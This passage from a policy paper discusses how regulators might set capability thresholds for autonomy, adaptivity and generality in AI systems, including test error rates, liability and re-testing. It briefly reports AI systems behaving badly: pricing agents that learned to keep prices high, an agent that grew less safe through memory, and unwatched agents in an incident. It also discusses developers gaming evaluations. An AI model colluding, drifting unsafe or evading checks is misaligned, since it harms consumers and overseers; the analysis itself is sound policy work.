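Companies have set thresholds for dangerous skills, even though these are also hard to measure. Survey participants agreed that weak evaluations make capability thresholds difficult to set (1.21), yet they supported having them (1.13). The accuracy a regulator needs depends on what happens when a system crosses the threshold. A rough score is enough if the result is another week of tests, but if the result is a ban, a factor-of-two error could cost a developer a great deal of money or leave the public unprotected.

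Developers could also aim to stay just below a threshold. Participants agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. They were even more worried that companies would play down risks (1.44). A developer might clear an agent's memory just before a test of adaptivity, or release it with an approval prompt that every customer switches off.

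Some of this would be welcome, because Aguirre wants companies to build narrower or more passive systems to avoid liability. A developer that really did so would be complying with the rule. The problem arises when a developer lowers a system's score without really changing the system. Aguirre's definitions address some of these tricks by counting what someone could easily make a system do. The compute rules also count the training of any larger model that a smaller one was distilled from, which closes a gap in a simple compute threshold.

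A rule that applies only when all three scores are high is easier to evade than one that applies when any score is high, because the developer can lower whichever score is easiest to change instead of having to lower every high one. Outside checks would make both kinds of rule harder to evade, and the statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

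### Cost and responsibility

Three thresholds require three sets of tests, and each set can give wrong results. Suppose each set wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems and the errors are independent. A rule that acts on any one positive result would flag about 14% of harmless systems, while a rule that requires all three would flag almost none. But if each set has an 80% chance of detecting a system that is over its limit, the first rule would catch 99% of systems that are over all three limits, and the second would catch only 51%. A regulator choosing between these rules has to decide whether it is worse to flag harmless systems or to miss ones that are over the limits.

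Testing in stages would reduce the work. Compute and simple questions about a system's design can serve as first filters. If an assistant stores nothing between conversations and its weights never change, there is no need to spend weeks measuring how it learns. Staged testing would spare most small developers the longer tests, but compute is a bad filter for simple programs such as Knight's, which would need rules based on their use.

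More thresholds could also make it less clear who is responsible. The company that trains a model has the most control over its generality and autonomous capability. That company's customer decides how long the model may work alone, and a third company may store the model's memories. If the system then harms someone, each company could plausibly blame the others. Engin and Hand describe an emergency dispatch system in which responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers as the system takes on more of the work.

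Aguirre proposes joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible party and the companies divide the cost among themselves. This protects victims, but a small customer could have to pay for a large developer's mistake. Regulators could instead assign each limit to whoever can change the property. The developer would test autonomous capability, the customer would be responsible for the time between checks, and whoever controlled the memory would arrange new tests as the memory grew. That would be clearer than a combined score, because no single company controls everything that goes into one.

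### Three roles for each property

A rule could give a property its own threshold, use it to tighten the threshold for a dangerous skill, or use it to trigger a new test. Consider a hospital's network assistant, which can work alone and remembers what it has done. If autonomy had its own threshold, the assistant would have to stop for a check after four hours, whatever it was doing. If the rule instead tightened the threshold for hacking, the developer would need strong safeguards at a lower level of hacking skill than for a chatbot. If the rule triggered new tests, the assistant would have to repeat its safety tests after, say, every 1,000 jobs.

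The table rates how well the evidence supports each role.

| Property | Threshold of its own | Tightens a domain threshold | Triggers re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Strong: Knight Capital | Strong for cyberattack, weak for biology | Some: people may stop checking a system they trust |
| Adaptivity | Some: simulated pricing programs | Weak: few tests isolate its effect on dangerous skills | Strong: agents that became less safe as they learned |
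| Generality | Weak: no clear case of harm | Some: misuse can require several skills | Some: new tools can add new uses |

The case for a separate threshold is strongest for autonomy, but the evidence favours limiting deployment rather than the model itself. Knight needed a cap on unchecked trades, and testing the program's general ability would have been useless. There is also a good case for tightening the domain threshold for cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute's July incident went as far as it did because nobody was watching the agents, and OpenAI already includes the ability to work without human intervention in its highest cyber threshold. The same approach could be harmful in biology if it led regulators to relax requirements for models that only give advice.

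A change in permitted autonomy could also trigger a new test. Suppose doctors overrule a diagnostic system in 20% of cases in its first month and in 1% a year later. The system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking its answers. The hospital could find out by slipping in some cases where the system's answer is known to be wrong and seeing how many the doctors catch.

For adaptivity, the best-supported role for a threshold is to trigger re-testing. SE-Agent became less safe through memory alone, so a limit on weight changes would not have caught the problem. Re-testing also allows useful learning to continue, and the FDA's change control plans are a working model for narrow products. Schuett and colleagues' participants favoured checking systems against thresholds at regular intervals (1.41), when a new version comes out (1.30) and after deployment (1.04). For a system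 that learns, it would be better to count the intervals in interactions than in days.

A fixed limit on learning has less support. It could come too late, as it would have if imposed after the simulated pricing programs had learned to keep prices high, and it could make a robot with worn joints less safe. A fixed limit might be easier to justify in a market where several sellers use learning programs and nobody can tell from the prices whether they are colluding.

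Generality is most useful for deciding what else to test. If a regulator also uses it to tighten a domain threshold, the tightening should depend on the skills that would help someone complete an attack, since a total score for breadth would count harmless knowledge just as much. New tools should likewise be assessed by the specific abilities they add. When a customer connects an office assistant to a laboratory, testers should first check what the assistant can now do there.
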